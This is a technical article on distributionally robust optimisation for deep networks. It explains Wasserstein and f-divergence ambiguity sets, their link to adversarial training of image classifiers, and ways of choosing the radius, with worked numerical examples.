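# Distributionally robust optimisation for deep networks and its relation to adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation

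## What it means to train for the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for choosing a model, or any other decision, when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. The modeller fixes a set of plausible distributions and picks the model whose highest expected loss across the set is smallest. In machine learning, the set usually holds distributions close to the training data. The aim is a model that still works when the data it is used on differ somewhat from the training data.

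### From average loss to worst-case loss

A neural network has trainable numbers, its parameters, written θ. A training example z consists of an input x (an image, say) and a label y, and the loss ℓ(θ; z) is a number that grows as the network's prediction for that example gets worse. Ordinary training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss on the n training examples:

(1/n) · [ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + ℓ(θ; zₙ)]

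Empirical risk minimisation trains a network to minimise its average loss over the n training examples. This average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution P̂, which puts probability 1/n on each example. A low average loss on the sample does not guarantee a low loss on other data, because the sample may not represent the population well, or the population may change after training.

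The robust problem replaces the single distribution P̂ with a set 𝒫, the ambiguity set:

minimise over θ the supremum, over P in 𝒫, of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)]

Here E_P is the expected value when the example Z comes from the distribution P, and the supremum is the largest such value over 𝒫, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest. For fixed θ, the supremum is the robust risk. If 𝒫 contains only P̂, the problem is ordinary training. If 𝒫 contains every distribution, only the worst possible example counts, and the model is likely to be too cautious to be useful. Useful choices of 𝒫 lie between these two cases.

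Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey published in *Acta Numerica* in 2025, trace distributionally robust optimisation to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973 and others revived in the late 1990s, uses no probabilities and guards against the worst single value in a set. Very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so sets defined by these moments include implausible distributions. From 2013 onwards, researchers therefore turned to sets of distributions close to the observed data. In deep learning, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated the defence of image classifiers as a robust optimisation problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and Sinha,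 Namkoong and Duchi (2017) trained networks against neighbourhoods of distributions in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*.

### Moving the data and reweighting the data

"Close to the observed data" can mean that the points have moved little on average, or that their probabilities have changed little. Suppose four training points lie at 0, 1, 2 and 5 on a line, and a fixed model's loss at position z is z. The average loss is 2. Shifting all four points right by 0.5, or only the last one from 5 to 7, raises the average to 2.5. Leaving the points in place but giving the point at 5 probability 0.4 and each of the others 0.2 raises it to 2.6.

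The Wasserstein distance measures change by movement. Its definition rests on the notion of a coupling, which is a plan for turning one distribution into another. The plan lists how much probability goes from each old position to each new one, in such a way that the amounts leaving each old position add up to its old probability and the amounts arriving at each new position add up to its new probability. Kuhn and colleagues compare it to instructions for reshaping a pile of sand. When the last point moves from 5 to 7, the obvious coupling leaves three quarters of the sand in place and carries one quarter a distance of 2, so the average distance is 0.5. A wasteful coupling might also swap the sand at 0 with the sand at 1, which gives the same final pile at an average distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance uses the cheapest plan. For a finite order p of at least 1, it is

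Wₚ(P, Q) = the minimum, over couplings, of (E[d(Z, Z′)ᵖ])^(1/p)

where d(Z, Z′) is the distance that a grain of sand travels. A higher order makes long journeys count for more. In the limit of infinite order only the longest journey matters: W∞ is the smallest distance such that some plan moves no sand farther than that.

An f-divergence measures how much a distribution has changed, using the ratios of new to old probabilities. For old probabilities p̂ᵢ and new probabilities pᵢ on the same points, it is the sum of p̂ᵢ · f(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ), where f is a convex function that is zero at 1. Choosing f(s) = (s − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, and f(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the reweighted example, the ratios are 0.8 for three points and 1.6 for the fourth, so the chi-square divergence is 0.12 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.054.

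| Change to the points 0, 1, 2, 5 | Average loss | W₁ | W₂ | W∞ | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move every point by 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | infinite |
| Move only the last point, by 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | infinite |
| Probability 0.4 on the last point, 0.2 on the others | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.22 | 3 | 0.12 |

The table has infinite entries because the chi-square and Kullback–Leibler divergences are infinite whenever the new distribution puts probability where the old one had none, even if a point has moved by only a thousandth. A ball defined by either divergence around the training data therefore contains only reweightings of the training examples, so the average loss in the example above cannot exceed 5, the highest loss in the sample. Some other f-divergences, such as total variation, allow a little probability on new points, but authors often rule that out explicitly. A Wasserstein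 ball includes distributions over inputs outside the sample, which Sinha and colleagues give as a reason for preferring it when the concern is unseen data. It includes reweightings too, as the last row of the table shows, but their distance from the training distribution depends on how far apart the points lie.

### Adversarial examples

The best-known reason to worry about moved inputs in deep learning is the adversarial example, an input that differs slightly from one the model classifies correctly, with the difference chosen to make the model misclassify it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that altering pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, can change the output of the image classifier GoogLeNet. Ordinary training offers little protection because such inputs almost never appear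 in the training sample.

Adversarial training puts them there. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, it solves

minimise over θ the average, over training examples, of the maximum of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + u, yᵢ) over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ δ

The norm ‖u‖ measures the size of the perturbation u. Each input may move by at most δ, and its label stays fixed. The inner maximisation searches for the worst u, and the outer minimisation updates θ against the result. Under mild conditions, this pointwise objective is the robust risk over a Wasserstein ball of infinite order. A ball of finite order limits only an average of the movements, so one input can move far if others do not move.

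The same min-max pattern applies to the parameters as well as the data. A trained network is at a sharp point if small changes to θ raise its loss greatly, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the loss under the worst such change.

### Why linear models are easy

For a linear model nobody has to search for the worst perturbation, because a formula gives it. The formula needs one more definition. The size of a vector depends on the norm: (3, −4) has size 5 in the Euclidean norm, 7 in the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) and 4 in the max norm (the largest absolute value). Each norm has a dual norm, which gives the most that a vector w can gain from a step of size 1:

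‖w‖∗ = the maximum of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1

Let w = (3, −4), and let the gain from a step u be w·u, where u has norm at most 1. If the max norm limits the step, the best choice is u = (1, −1) and the gain is 7, which is the L1 norm of w, because the L1 norm is the dual of the max norm. If the Euclidean norm limits the step, the best choice is u = (0.6, −0.8) and the gain is 5, which is the Euclidean norm of w, because the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

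Now suppose the model computes a linear score w·x + b. Moving the input from x to x + u changes the score by w·u, and the largest such change within radius δ is δ‖w‖∗. With coefficients (3, −4), the max norm and δ = 0.1, this change is 0.7. Because w·u does not depend on x, the same move does the most damage to every example with the same label. For a given norm and δ, the size of the change depends only on the coefficients.

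Goodfellow and colleagues worked this out for logistic regression, the standard linear classifier. With labels of +1 and −1, write m = y(w·x + b) for the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). Under the worst perturbation in the max norm it becomes

log(1 + exp(−m + δ‖w‖₁))

An example with margin 1 has an ordinary loss of 0.31; with δ‖w‖₁ = 0.7, its worst-case loss is 0.55. The effect can be large in high dimensions because small changes to many coordinates add up. If the n coefficients have average magnitude a, the score moves by δ·a·n, although no coordinate moves by more than δ. On handwritten 3s and 7s from the MNIST data set, this attack with δ = 0.25 raised a logistic regression model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

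The result looks like regularisation, the common practice of adding a penalty on large coefficients to the training loss, except that here the penalty sits inside the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this penalty fades once the margins are large enough, whereas an ordinary L1 penalty never does. The practical difference can be large. In their experiments with maxout networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with δ = 0.25, while an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept the training error above 5%.

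With a Wasserstein ball of order 1, the penalty does come out of the loss. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, proved that for linear classifiers with fixed labels and a broad class of losses, the robust risk equals

average loss + δ · L · ‖w‖∗

where L is the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the margin (1 for the logistic loss). The robust problem has become a regularised one, and ordinary software can solve it. The reason is that an order-1 ball limits only the average distance. Kuhn and colleagues construct distributions that approach the worst case by sending an ever smaller share of the data ever farther away, out to where the loss rises at its full slope. The four-point example obeys the same rule. Its loss has slope 1 everywhere, so a budget of 0.5 adds exactly 0.5 to the average, whether one point spends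 the budget or all four share it.

In linear regression with squared error, the robust risk depends on the order of the distance. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) gives this risk for every order from 2 to infinity. At infinite order, each absolute error |w·xᵢ − yᵢ| grows by δ‖w‖∗ before squaring. At order 2, the robust risk is (root-mean-square error + δ‖w‖∗)², and minimising this gives the square-root Lasso when the max norm measures the moves. If two examples have errors of 1 and 3 and δ‖w‖∗ = 1, the ordinary average loss is 5 and the infinite-order robust risk is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10. The order-2 risk is about 10.5, slightly higher because more of the budget can go to the example with the larger error. Below order 2, the robust risk is infinite because squared error grows faster than the distance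 raised to that order.

### What changes with a network

With θ fixed, a deep network's loss is a complicated nonlinear function of the input. In logistic regression, the input affects the loss only through one linear score, so the most harmful direction is the same everywhere. In a deep network, hidden units switch on and off as the input changes, so the most harmful direction at x may differ from the one a short distance away. The loss is also generally not concave in the input. Gradient ascent can reach the maximum of a concave function because there are no separate peaks, but on a network's loss it may stop at a lower peak.

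Two hidden units are enough to cause trouble. Suppose that the loss at a one-dimensional input x is

max(0, x) + 5 · max(0, −x − 0.5)

and that the training input is 0.1, with δ = 1. The slope at 0.1 is +1, so the linear formula gives a move to the right and a worst-case loss of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The true worst case lies to the left, at −0.9, where the loss is 2. Small uphill steps from 0.1 would never get there. Using the steepest slope found anywhere, which is 5, gives 5.1. That is a valid upper bound, but a loose one.

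The general theory has the same gap. For any loss with a bounded slope, average loss plus δ times the steepest slope is an upper bound on the robust risk over an order-1 ball. Kuhn and colleagues show that the bound is exact when the loss is convex in the data and the data may move anywhere, but a network's loss generally is not convex in its input. Finding the steepest slope is also NP-hard, even for some simple convex functions. (A fast general algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems.) For smooth nonlinear losses, Gao and colleagues show only that robust optimisation is asymptotically equivalent to penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. Sinha and colleagues prove that searching directly for the worst perturbation is also NP-hard for networks built from rectified linear units, the max(0, ·) functions of the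 example above.

Researchers disagree about how well the linear picture applies to real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. As evidence, they treated the loss as linear around each input and took a single step of size δ along the sign of its gradient. On MNIST, with δ = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against the linearity assumption. Original inputs and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was markedly less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The two findings are compatible because a linear approximation can be good enough to find a damaging perturbation and still miss the worst one, which determines the robust risk. According to Abdollahpoorrostam,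 Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, the best one can hope for against a reasonably strong adversary is an approximate solution of the inner maximisation, which usually comes from repeated gradient steps.

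## Choosing the set of distributions and its size

Before training a robust model, the modeller has to decide which changes in the data it should withstand. These changes may move the examples themselves or only change their probabilities. If examples can move, the modeller also needs a way to measure each move, a rule for combining the moves of many examples, and a limit on the total. In a Wasserstein ball, these are the ground cost, the order and the radius.

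### What each kind of set permits

Distributionally robust optimisation can be pictured as training against an adversary who picks the worst distribution in the set. A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move inputs, so it suits a classifier that will be given images an attacker has altered or readings from a sensor that has drifted. An f-divergence ball only lets the adversary reweight the training examples, so it suits a population whose make-up may change. For example, a hospital might train a model mostly on younger patients and later treat mostly older ones. Reweighting covers this change if the sample includes some older patients. It does not protect against adversarial examples, and in classification it can even leave the best classifier unchanged.

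If every training example has a group label, such as a region, the modeller can use all mixtures of the groups as the ambiguity set. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. With group losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the robust risk is 0.9, however few examples the last group has. This set protects small groups whose high losses would have little effect on the average over the whole sample, but it does not cover changes in the distribution within a group.

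Some sets combine transport with reweighting. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study sets in which the adversary first reweights the examples and then moves them. The price of a distribution P is

the minimum, over intermediate distributions Q, of [f-divergence of Q from P̂ + transport cost from Q to P]

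In the previous section's example, the four points are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the loss at z is z. Raising the probability of the last point to 0.4 gives a chi-square divergence of 0.12. Moving that probability from 5 to 6 adds a transport distance of 0.4. Together, the two steps total 0.52 and raise the average loss from 2 to 3. In adversarial training, the transport step creates the altered inputs, and the reweighting step makes training concentrate on the most damaging ones. Birrell and Shen cite earlier experiments in which the combination made networks more robust than transport alone. The modeller must choose how to weight the two terms against each other, because a unit of chi-square divergence and a unit of distance have no natural relation.

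Entropic, or Sinkhorn, sets are a further attempt to make transport easier to compute. A generative model offers another way to allow new inputs. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, object that f-divergence balls exclude new inputs, while approximations to Wasserstein balls can include many distributions that look nothing like real data. They use a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step. Their set contains the distributions this model can produce when the adversary changes its parameters but keeps its reconstruction loss below a limit. This loss measures how well the model restores training examples after noise has been added.

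The limit on reconstruction loss bounds a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but with the two distributions in the opposite order from the usual ball. This reversed divergence is infinite only if the new distribution assigns zero probability to a region where the original assigned some. The adversary can therefore add new kinds of inputs, but it must keep some probability wherever the original distribution had it.

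Wen and Yang trained models on Californian data from 2023 and 2024 to forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, then tested them on 14 data sets from other years and regions.

| Training method | Mean squared error, average of 14 | Worst of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Training with extra data from a diffusion model | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
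| Wasserstein ball inside a generative model's latent space | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| Generative ambiguity set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

The generative set did best, but part of its advantage came from the diffusion model itself. Adding the model's samples to the training data was enough to bring the average error below that of both classical balls. The Kullback–Leibler ball also beat the Wasserstein ball on average, although it cannot produce new inputs. The shifts were natural differences between places and years, with no attacker, so the ranking may not hold for adversarial images.

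### The ground cost

The ground cost is the price of moving one unit of probability from one example to another. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, use the standard choice for image classification:

cost of moving (x, y) to (x′, y′) = ‖x − x′‖ if y′ = y, and infinity otherwise

Setting the distance between examples with different labels to infinity stops the adversary from changing labels. If that distance were small, the adversary could often raise the loss most per unit of distance by relabelling an example that the network classifies confidently. The network would then train against labelling errors instead of altered images.

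A finite transport cost for changing labels makes sense when the labels are unreliable. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response variable that contains a small unknown contamination. Letting the response change also alters the penalty on the model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (Zhang, Mao and Wang, 2026) studies linear models that predict a chosen quantile, such as the 90th percentile, and lets inputs and responses change together. The resulting penalty is proportional to the dual norm of (w, −1), where w holds the coefficients and the −1 corresponds to the response. For w = (3, −4) and the Euclidean norm, the dual norm is √26, about 5.10, compared with 5 when only the inputs can change. The penalty is positive even when w = 0, because changing the responses alone can increase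 the model's loss.

The norm determines how the adversary can spread a change across one input. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing a third of these numbers by 4/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean size 32 × 4/255, or about 0.5. Bai and colleagues use this as a rough conversion between the two norms, but neither ball contains the other. Under a Euclidean limit of 0.5, the adversary can change a single number by 0.5, which exceeds a max-norm limit of 8/255. Under that max-norm limit, the adversary can change all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, a perturbation of Euclidean size 1.74.

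Norms of pixel differences can also be large for some harmless changes. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel keeps its content intact but can change many pixel values by a large amount, putting the shifted photograph outside a small ball around the original.

The ground cost can be a function other than a norm. If it is zero up to a distance δ and infinite beyond it, the result is a pointwise attack that can move each input anywhere within a ball of radius δ. Birrell and Shen also analyse softer versions, which allow moves beyond δ but add a penalty that grows with the excess distance. The attack can then move an input just outside the ball if doing so raises the loss enough. They cite experiments in which training with soft limits improved robustness.

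The transport cost can also be learned from the data. An ordinary norm treats every direction alike, although moves in some directions barely affect the loss. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a different weight for each direction. Among sets with the same estimated probability of containing the true distribution, the method looks for the one with the lowest worst-case loss. It estimates that probability by repeatedly resampling the training set with replacement and counting how often the resampled distribution lies within the radius of the original one. The experiments cover portfolio choice and linear regression, where the inner problem has an exact convex form that a deep network lacks.

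### Infinite order and pointwise adversarial training

The order p determines how the moves of different examples add up. At infinite order, the robust problem becomes the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) proves this for any fixed θ. The proof takes a few lines if labels cannot change and every maximum exists.

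Let A be the robust risk over the Wasserstein ball of infinite order and radius δ around the training data. Let B be the pointwise adversarial loss, which is the average over training examples of the worst loss within distance δ of each example.

1. A is at least B. Move every training input to its own worst point within δ. No probability travels farther than δ, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball. Its expected loss is B.
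2. A is at most B. Take any distribution in the ball. Some transport plan reaches it without moving any probability farther than δ. Everything that leaves xᵢ therefore lands at points within δ of xᵢ, where the loss cannot exceed the maximum for example i. Averaging over the examples gives at most B.

Hence A = B. Because this holds for every θ, the two training problems also have the same solutions.

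### Why a finite order gives a stronger adversary

When the order p is finite, step 1 still works. If no input moves farther than δ, the average of the p-th powers of the moves is at most δᵖ, so the pointwise attack is still allowed. Step 2 fails, because an input may now move farther than δ if others move less. The robust risk is therefore at least as large as the pointwise loss. Liu and colleagues note more generally that the Wasserstein distance between two distributions can only grow with the order, so a ball of fixed radius δ shrinks as p rises.

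Staib and Jegelka describe the finite-order adversary as someone who shares out one budget. For n examples with moves u₁, …, uₙ, the constraint is

(1/n) · [‖u₁‖ᵖ + … + ‖uₙ‖ᵖ] ≤ δᵖ

When the loss has bounded slope, maximising the average loss under this constraint gives almost exactly the robust risk. The two can differ because the worst-case distribution may split one example between two destinations, but the difference vanishes as n grows.

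The same δ can allow very different attacks at different orders. When pixel values run from 0 to 1 and distance is measured in the max norm, a move of size 1 is enough to turn any image into any other. With 50,000 images and δ = 8/255, an adversary at infinite order cannot do this to any image. At order 2, the budget is δ² = 0.00098 per image on average, which is enough to replace 49 images completely. At order 1, the budget is δ = 0.031 per image on average, which is enough to replace 1,568.

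The difference is easiest to see in classification error. Suppose a classifier gets all of 100 training points right and the nearest point to its decision boundary is 0.5 away. A pointwise attack with δ = 0.001 causes no errors. An adversary with an order-1 ball of the same radius can move a fifth of the nearest point's probability, or 0.002 of the total, across the boundary, for an error of 0.2%. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, prove that for a small enough radius, the worst-case error equals the training error plus δ divided by the smallest distance to the boundary among correctly classified points. Among classifiers with the lowest training error, the best one is therefore the one with the largest such distance, which makes it a maximum-margin classifier. At a large radius, the solution instead maximises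 the average distance over a certain fraction of the points closest to the boundary.

### Linear regression with a budget for each example

For linear regression with squared error, Stefansson and colleagues prove that the picture of a shared budget is exact. Let rᵢ = |w·xᵢ − yᵢ| be the error on example i, and let tᵢ be the distance that the adversary may move its input. If labels are fixed and p is between 2 and infinity, the robust risk is

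the maximum of (1/n) · Σ (rᵢ + tᵢ‖w‖∗)², over budgets tᵢ ≥ 0 with (1/n) · Σ tᵢᵖ ≤ δᵖ

This is adversarial linear regression with a separate budget for each example. Earlier work had shown that the expression is a lower bound on the robust risk or approximately equal to it. At infinite order, the constraint prevents any tᵢ from exceeding δ, so the adversary sets them all to δ.

At order 2, expanding the square gives the solution. Write R for the root-mean-square error. The average becomes

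R² + 2‖w‖∗ · (average of rᵢtᵢ) + ‖w‖∗² · (average of tᵢ²)

The last average is at most δ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of rᵢtᵢ is at most Rδ, and it reaches Rδ when the budgets are proportional to the errors, with tᵢ = δrᵢ/R. The total is then (R + δ‖w‖∗)², the order-2 formula from the previous section.

In the earlier example with errors of 1 and 3, take ‖w‖∗ = 1 and δ = 1. Then R = √5 ≈ 2.236. The budgets are 1/2.236 = 0.447 and 3/2.236 = 1.342, and their squares average 1, as the constraint requires. The errors grow to 1.447 and 4.342, and their squares average 10.47. Order 3 has no simple formula like this, but a numerical solution gives a value in between.

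| Order | Budget for the error of 1 | Budget for the error of 3 | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.447 | 1.342 | 10.47 |
| 3 | 0.755 | 1.162 | 10.20 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 | 10 |

As the order rises, the budgets become more equal and the adversary becomes weaker. Here the difference is under 5% because the adversary can only shift budget between two examples with fairly similar errors.

A network's loss follows the same pattern for small δ. Let gᵢ be the dual norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to input i, and let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. Bai and colleagues show that, for a loss with bounded slope, the robust risk is approximately

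average loss + δG, where G = (average of gᵢ^q)^(1/q)

and that, to first order, the best attack moves input i by δ(gᵢ/G)^(q−1). At infinite order, q is 1, so G is the mean gradient norm and every input moves by δ. At order 2, G is the root-mean-square gradient norm, and the moves are proportional to the gradient norms. As p falls towards 1, G approaches the largest gradient norm in the sample. If two examples have gradient norms of 1 and 3, the loss rises by 2 per unit of δ at infinite order, by 2.24 at order 2, and by almost 3 when p is close to 1. The formula leaves out curvature, so it becomes unreliable as δ grows.

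In trained networks, the order can matter much more than in the two-example calculation. Bai and colleagues tested networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. Under a strong pointwise attack in the max norm with δ = 8/255, average accuracy was 57.7%. Under their order-2 attack with the same δ, it was 45.5%. With the Euclidean norm and δ = 0.5, the figures were 75.8% and 61.7%. The order-2 adversary leaves images that the network already gets wrong unchanged and moves those close to the decision boundary only a little. It can then move images slightly too far away for the pointwise attack by more than δ. The attack succeeded only with a loss function that ignores misclassified images. With the usual cross-entropy loss, accuracy in the max-norm test was 61.3%, higher than under the pointwise attack. Since the order-2 adversary can do everything the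 pointwise adversary can, this result shows that a poor search can hide the advantage of a larger set.

Staib and Jegelka trained networks on handwritten digits from MNIST against an adversary that learned a budget for each example, with δ = 0.1 and orders 2, 3, 4 and 7. The budgets gathered more closely around 0.1 as the order rose. Although this adversary is stronger than the pointwise one, ordinary adversarial training with repeated gradient steps produced the best defence against pointwise attacks. The finite-order robust risk is an upper bound on the pointwise loss, but the θ that minimises the bound need not minimise the pointwise loss. Staib and Jegelka also suspected that their algorithm had not reached the optimum.

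### Setting the radius by threat

When the concern is an attacker, the radius describes what the attacker can do. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses a radius of 0.5 in the Euclidean norm or 8/255 in the max norm, which lets each colour value change by at most eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. These radii are conventions for changes that leave the right label obvious, and other applications may need different ones. Bai and colleagues consider smaller radii suitable for order 2, because a finite-order adversary is stronger at the same radius δ.

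A threat radius does not depend on the amount of training data, since collecting more images does not weaken the attacker. Birrell and Shen contrast this with a radius that serves to prevent overfitting, which should shrink to zero as the sample grows. With a fixed radius, the statistical problem is whether the lowest robust risk on the training sample is close to the lowest robust risk in the population. For losses between 0 and B, they prove that the probability of a gap in either given direction of more than t, beyond a term for the complexity of the set of networks, is at most

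exp(−2nt²/B²)

With n = 50,000, B = 1 and t = 0.01, this is exp(−10), or about 0.00005. The complexity term is harder to control because it goes to zero only under certain conditions on the set of networks, and for large networks it may far exceed t.

### Why the ball cannot contain the true distribution of images

The oldest statistical rule is to make the ball large enough to contain the population distribution with high probability. The robust risk is then an upper bound on the population's expected loss for every θ at once, whatever the loss function. Staib and Jegelka point out that this approach can also handle attacks on new data. If the population lies within δ₁ of the training data, an attack that moves the population by δ₂ leaves it within δ₁ + δ₂ of the training data, by the triangle inequality. Training with radius δ₁ + δ₂ would therefore cover both the sampling error and the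 attack.

For images, δ₁ is far too large. Write D for the number of values in one input. In high dimensions, the expected distance between sample and population has a bound of the form K · n^(−1/D), where K depends on p and D. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and D = 3,072,

50,000^(−1/3,072) = exp(−10.82/3,072) = 0.9965

Fifty thousand images therefore reduce the bound by only 0.35% from its value for a single image. Halving it would take 2^3,072 times as many images. With K = 1 and moves measured in the max norm, the radius would be nearly 1, about 32 times the usual threat radius of 8/255. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a ball of radius 1 contains every distribution of images with the same label frequencies, and a network can do well on all of them only by ignoring the image.

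When the transport cost of changing a label is infinite, a ball of finite radius around the sample distribution can contain the population distribution only if the two have exactly the same class frequencies. Otherwise, the distance between them is infinite.

### Recovering a rate of n^(−1/2)

A ball that contains the population distribution protects against every possible loss function, but protection is needed only for the losses the network can produce. For a fixed θ, each example contributes a single number, its loss, and the average of n such numbers typically differs from its expected value by about their standard deviation divided by √n, whatever the dimension of the input. The robust risk exceeds the average loss by roughly δ times a measure of the loss's slope, so a radius δ of order n^(−1/2) can cover the sampling error if the loss varies enough with the input. Covering the error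 for all θ at once is harder, but it is necessary because training picks the θ that does best on this particular sample.

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credits Blanchet and colleagues with the first rule for choosing a radius of order n^(−1/2) that avoids the dimension problem. Their ball only has to contain some distribution for which the population's best solution is also the best, rather than the population distribution itself. Their result holds in the limit of large samples with the dimension fixed, so it is of little help when an image has thousands of values. Other researchers had proved finite-sample versions for linear models with order-1 Wasserstein balls.

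Gao's own theorem covers general losses and finite samples for orders 1 to 2. If the radius is of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, then with high probability the population loss is at most the robust risk plus a remainder of order 1/n, for all θ simultaneously. The theorem makes strong assumptions, including that the population has light tails, so that extreme inputs are very rare, and that the set of loss functions is not too complex. At order 1, each loss needs a bounded slope. At order 2, its gradient must also change smoothly, a condition that networks built from rectified linear units violate. The theorem does not cover infinite order, so it does not apply to pointwise adversarial training.

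Linear regression permits a concrete rule. Stefansson and colleagues assume that the true relation is linear, that the noise is Gaussian and that no input value exceeds M in size. They set

δ = K · M · √(log(D/ε)/n)

where K must exceed 2√π, about 3.54, if the max norm measures the moves. With probability above 1 − 4ε, the squared prediction error at the training inputs, measured against the true linear relation, then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2). If few of the true coefficients differ from zero and the inputs are not too strongly correlated, it shrinks like 1/n. For n = 50,000, D = 3,072, M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the rule gives a radius of about 0.056. The dimension now enters only through a logarithm. The modeller does not have to know how noisy the data are, and the same rule works for all orders from 2 to infinity.

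Zhang and colleagues also obtain guarantees of order n^(−1/2) for linear quantile regression at every order. They assume that certain moments are finite, which is weaker than the usual assumption of exponentially light tails.

An upper bound on the population loss is useful only if the bound is low. Liu and colleagues stress that a model too simple for the true relationship can satisfy the guarantee and still predict badly. They studied networks with limited slopes learning an unknown function with smoothness s (higher is smoother). The extra worst-case risk, compared with the best achievable, shrinks like n^(−s/(2D+3s)), up to a logarithm. For s = 1 and CIFAR-10's dimensions, that factor is 0.998. The n^(−1/2) radius avoids the dimension problem, but the problem returns when the network has to learn an arbitrary smooth function. These are worst-case bounds, and real images have far more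 structure than the theory assumes.

### Choosing the radius by validation

Statistical formulas for the radius tend to contain unknown constants, and their results can be far too cautious. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) therefore lists validation as an alternative. It also suggests a starting value from conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to build prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage. The resulting radius covers one quantile of the errors but does not guarantee that the ball contains the population distribution.

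Choosing the radius by K-fold cross-validation means splitting the data into K parts and training K times for every candidate radius, so five folds and ten radii require 50 robust training runs. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) avoids most of these runs by solving the ordinary problem and the fully robust problem, then using validation data to choose a weighted average of the two solutions. This works for portfolios because the average of two portfolios is also a sensible portfolio, but averaging the parameters of two separately trained networks usually gives a poor network.

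*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses one model to predict the centre of the ball and another to predict its radius from features such as sample size and recent volatility. It then uses held-out data to correct the radius so that it is large enough with a chosen probability.

The validation data must contain the kind of change that the model should withstand. If the modeller validates on unperturbed data from the same source as the training data, they will choose the radius that best prevents overfitting, which may be close to zero even if attackers are the main concern. For a known threat, the modeller should validate on attacked inputs. For an expected shift, data from another hospital or year are more informative than a random split.

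### Signs of a radius that is too small or too large

At a very small radius, robust training gives nearly the same model as ordinary training. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) reports a typical curve of performance against radius for portfolios built from 10, 100 and 500 observations, with radii from 0.0001 to 1. At the smallest radius, performance on new data matched that of the ordinary method. As the radius grew, performance improved, peaked and then declined as the portfolios became more cautious.

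In linear regression, Stefansson and colleagues find exact thresholds at both ends of the range of radii. If there are more input features than examples, and the examples are linearly independent, every radius below a positive threshold gives the model with the smallest dual norm among those that fit the training data perfectly, including its noise. This threshold is typically higher at order 2 than at higher orders, so a radius that prevents a perfect fit in adversarial training may still allow one in the square-root Lasso.

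A large enough radius makes w = 0 the best solution, so the model ignores its input. For two classes of equal size with labels +1 and −1, and a model without an intercept, their formula for the smallest such radius reduces to half the distance between the class averages, at every order from 2 to infinity. With that budget, an adversary can shift each class's inputs halfway towards the other class, so that the averages coincide.

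If a network ignores the image and gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1, its cross-entropy loss is log 10, or 2.30, under every distribution with the same label frequencies. The adversary therefore cannot raise the loss at any radius. If the robust training loss stays near 2.30 while ordinary training on the same data succeeds, the radius δ is probably too large, although failed optimisation can produce the same result. Training again with a smaller δ helps distinguish the two causes.

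## Replacing the worst distribution with one problem per example

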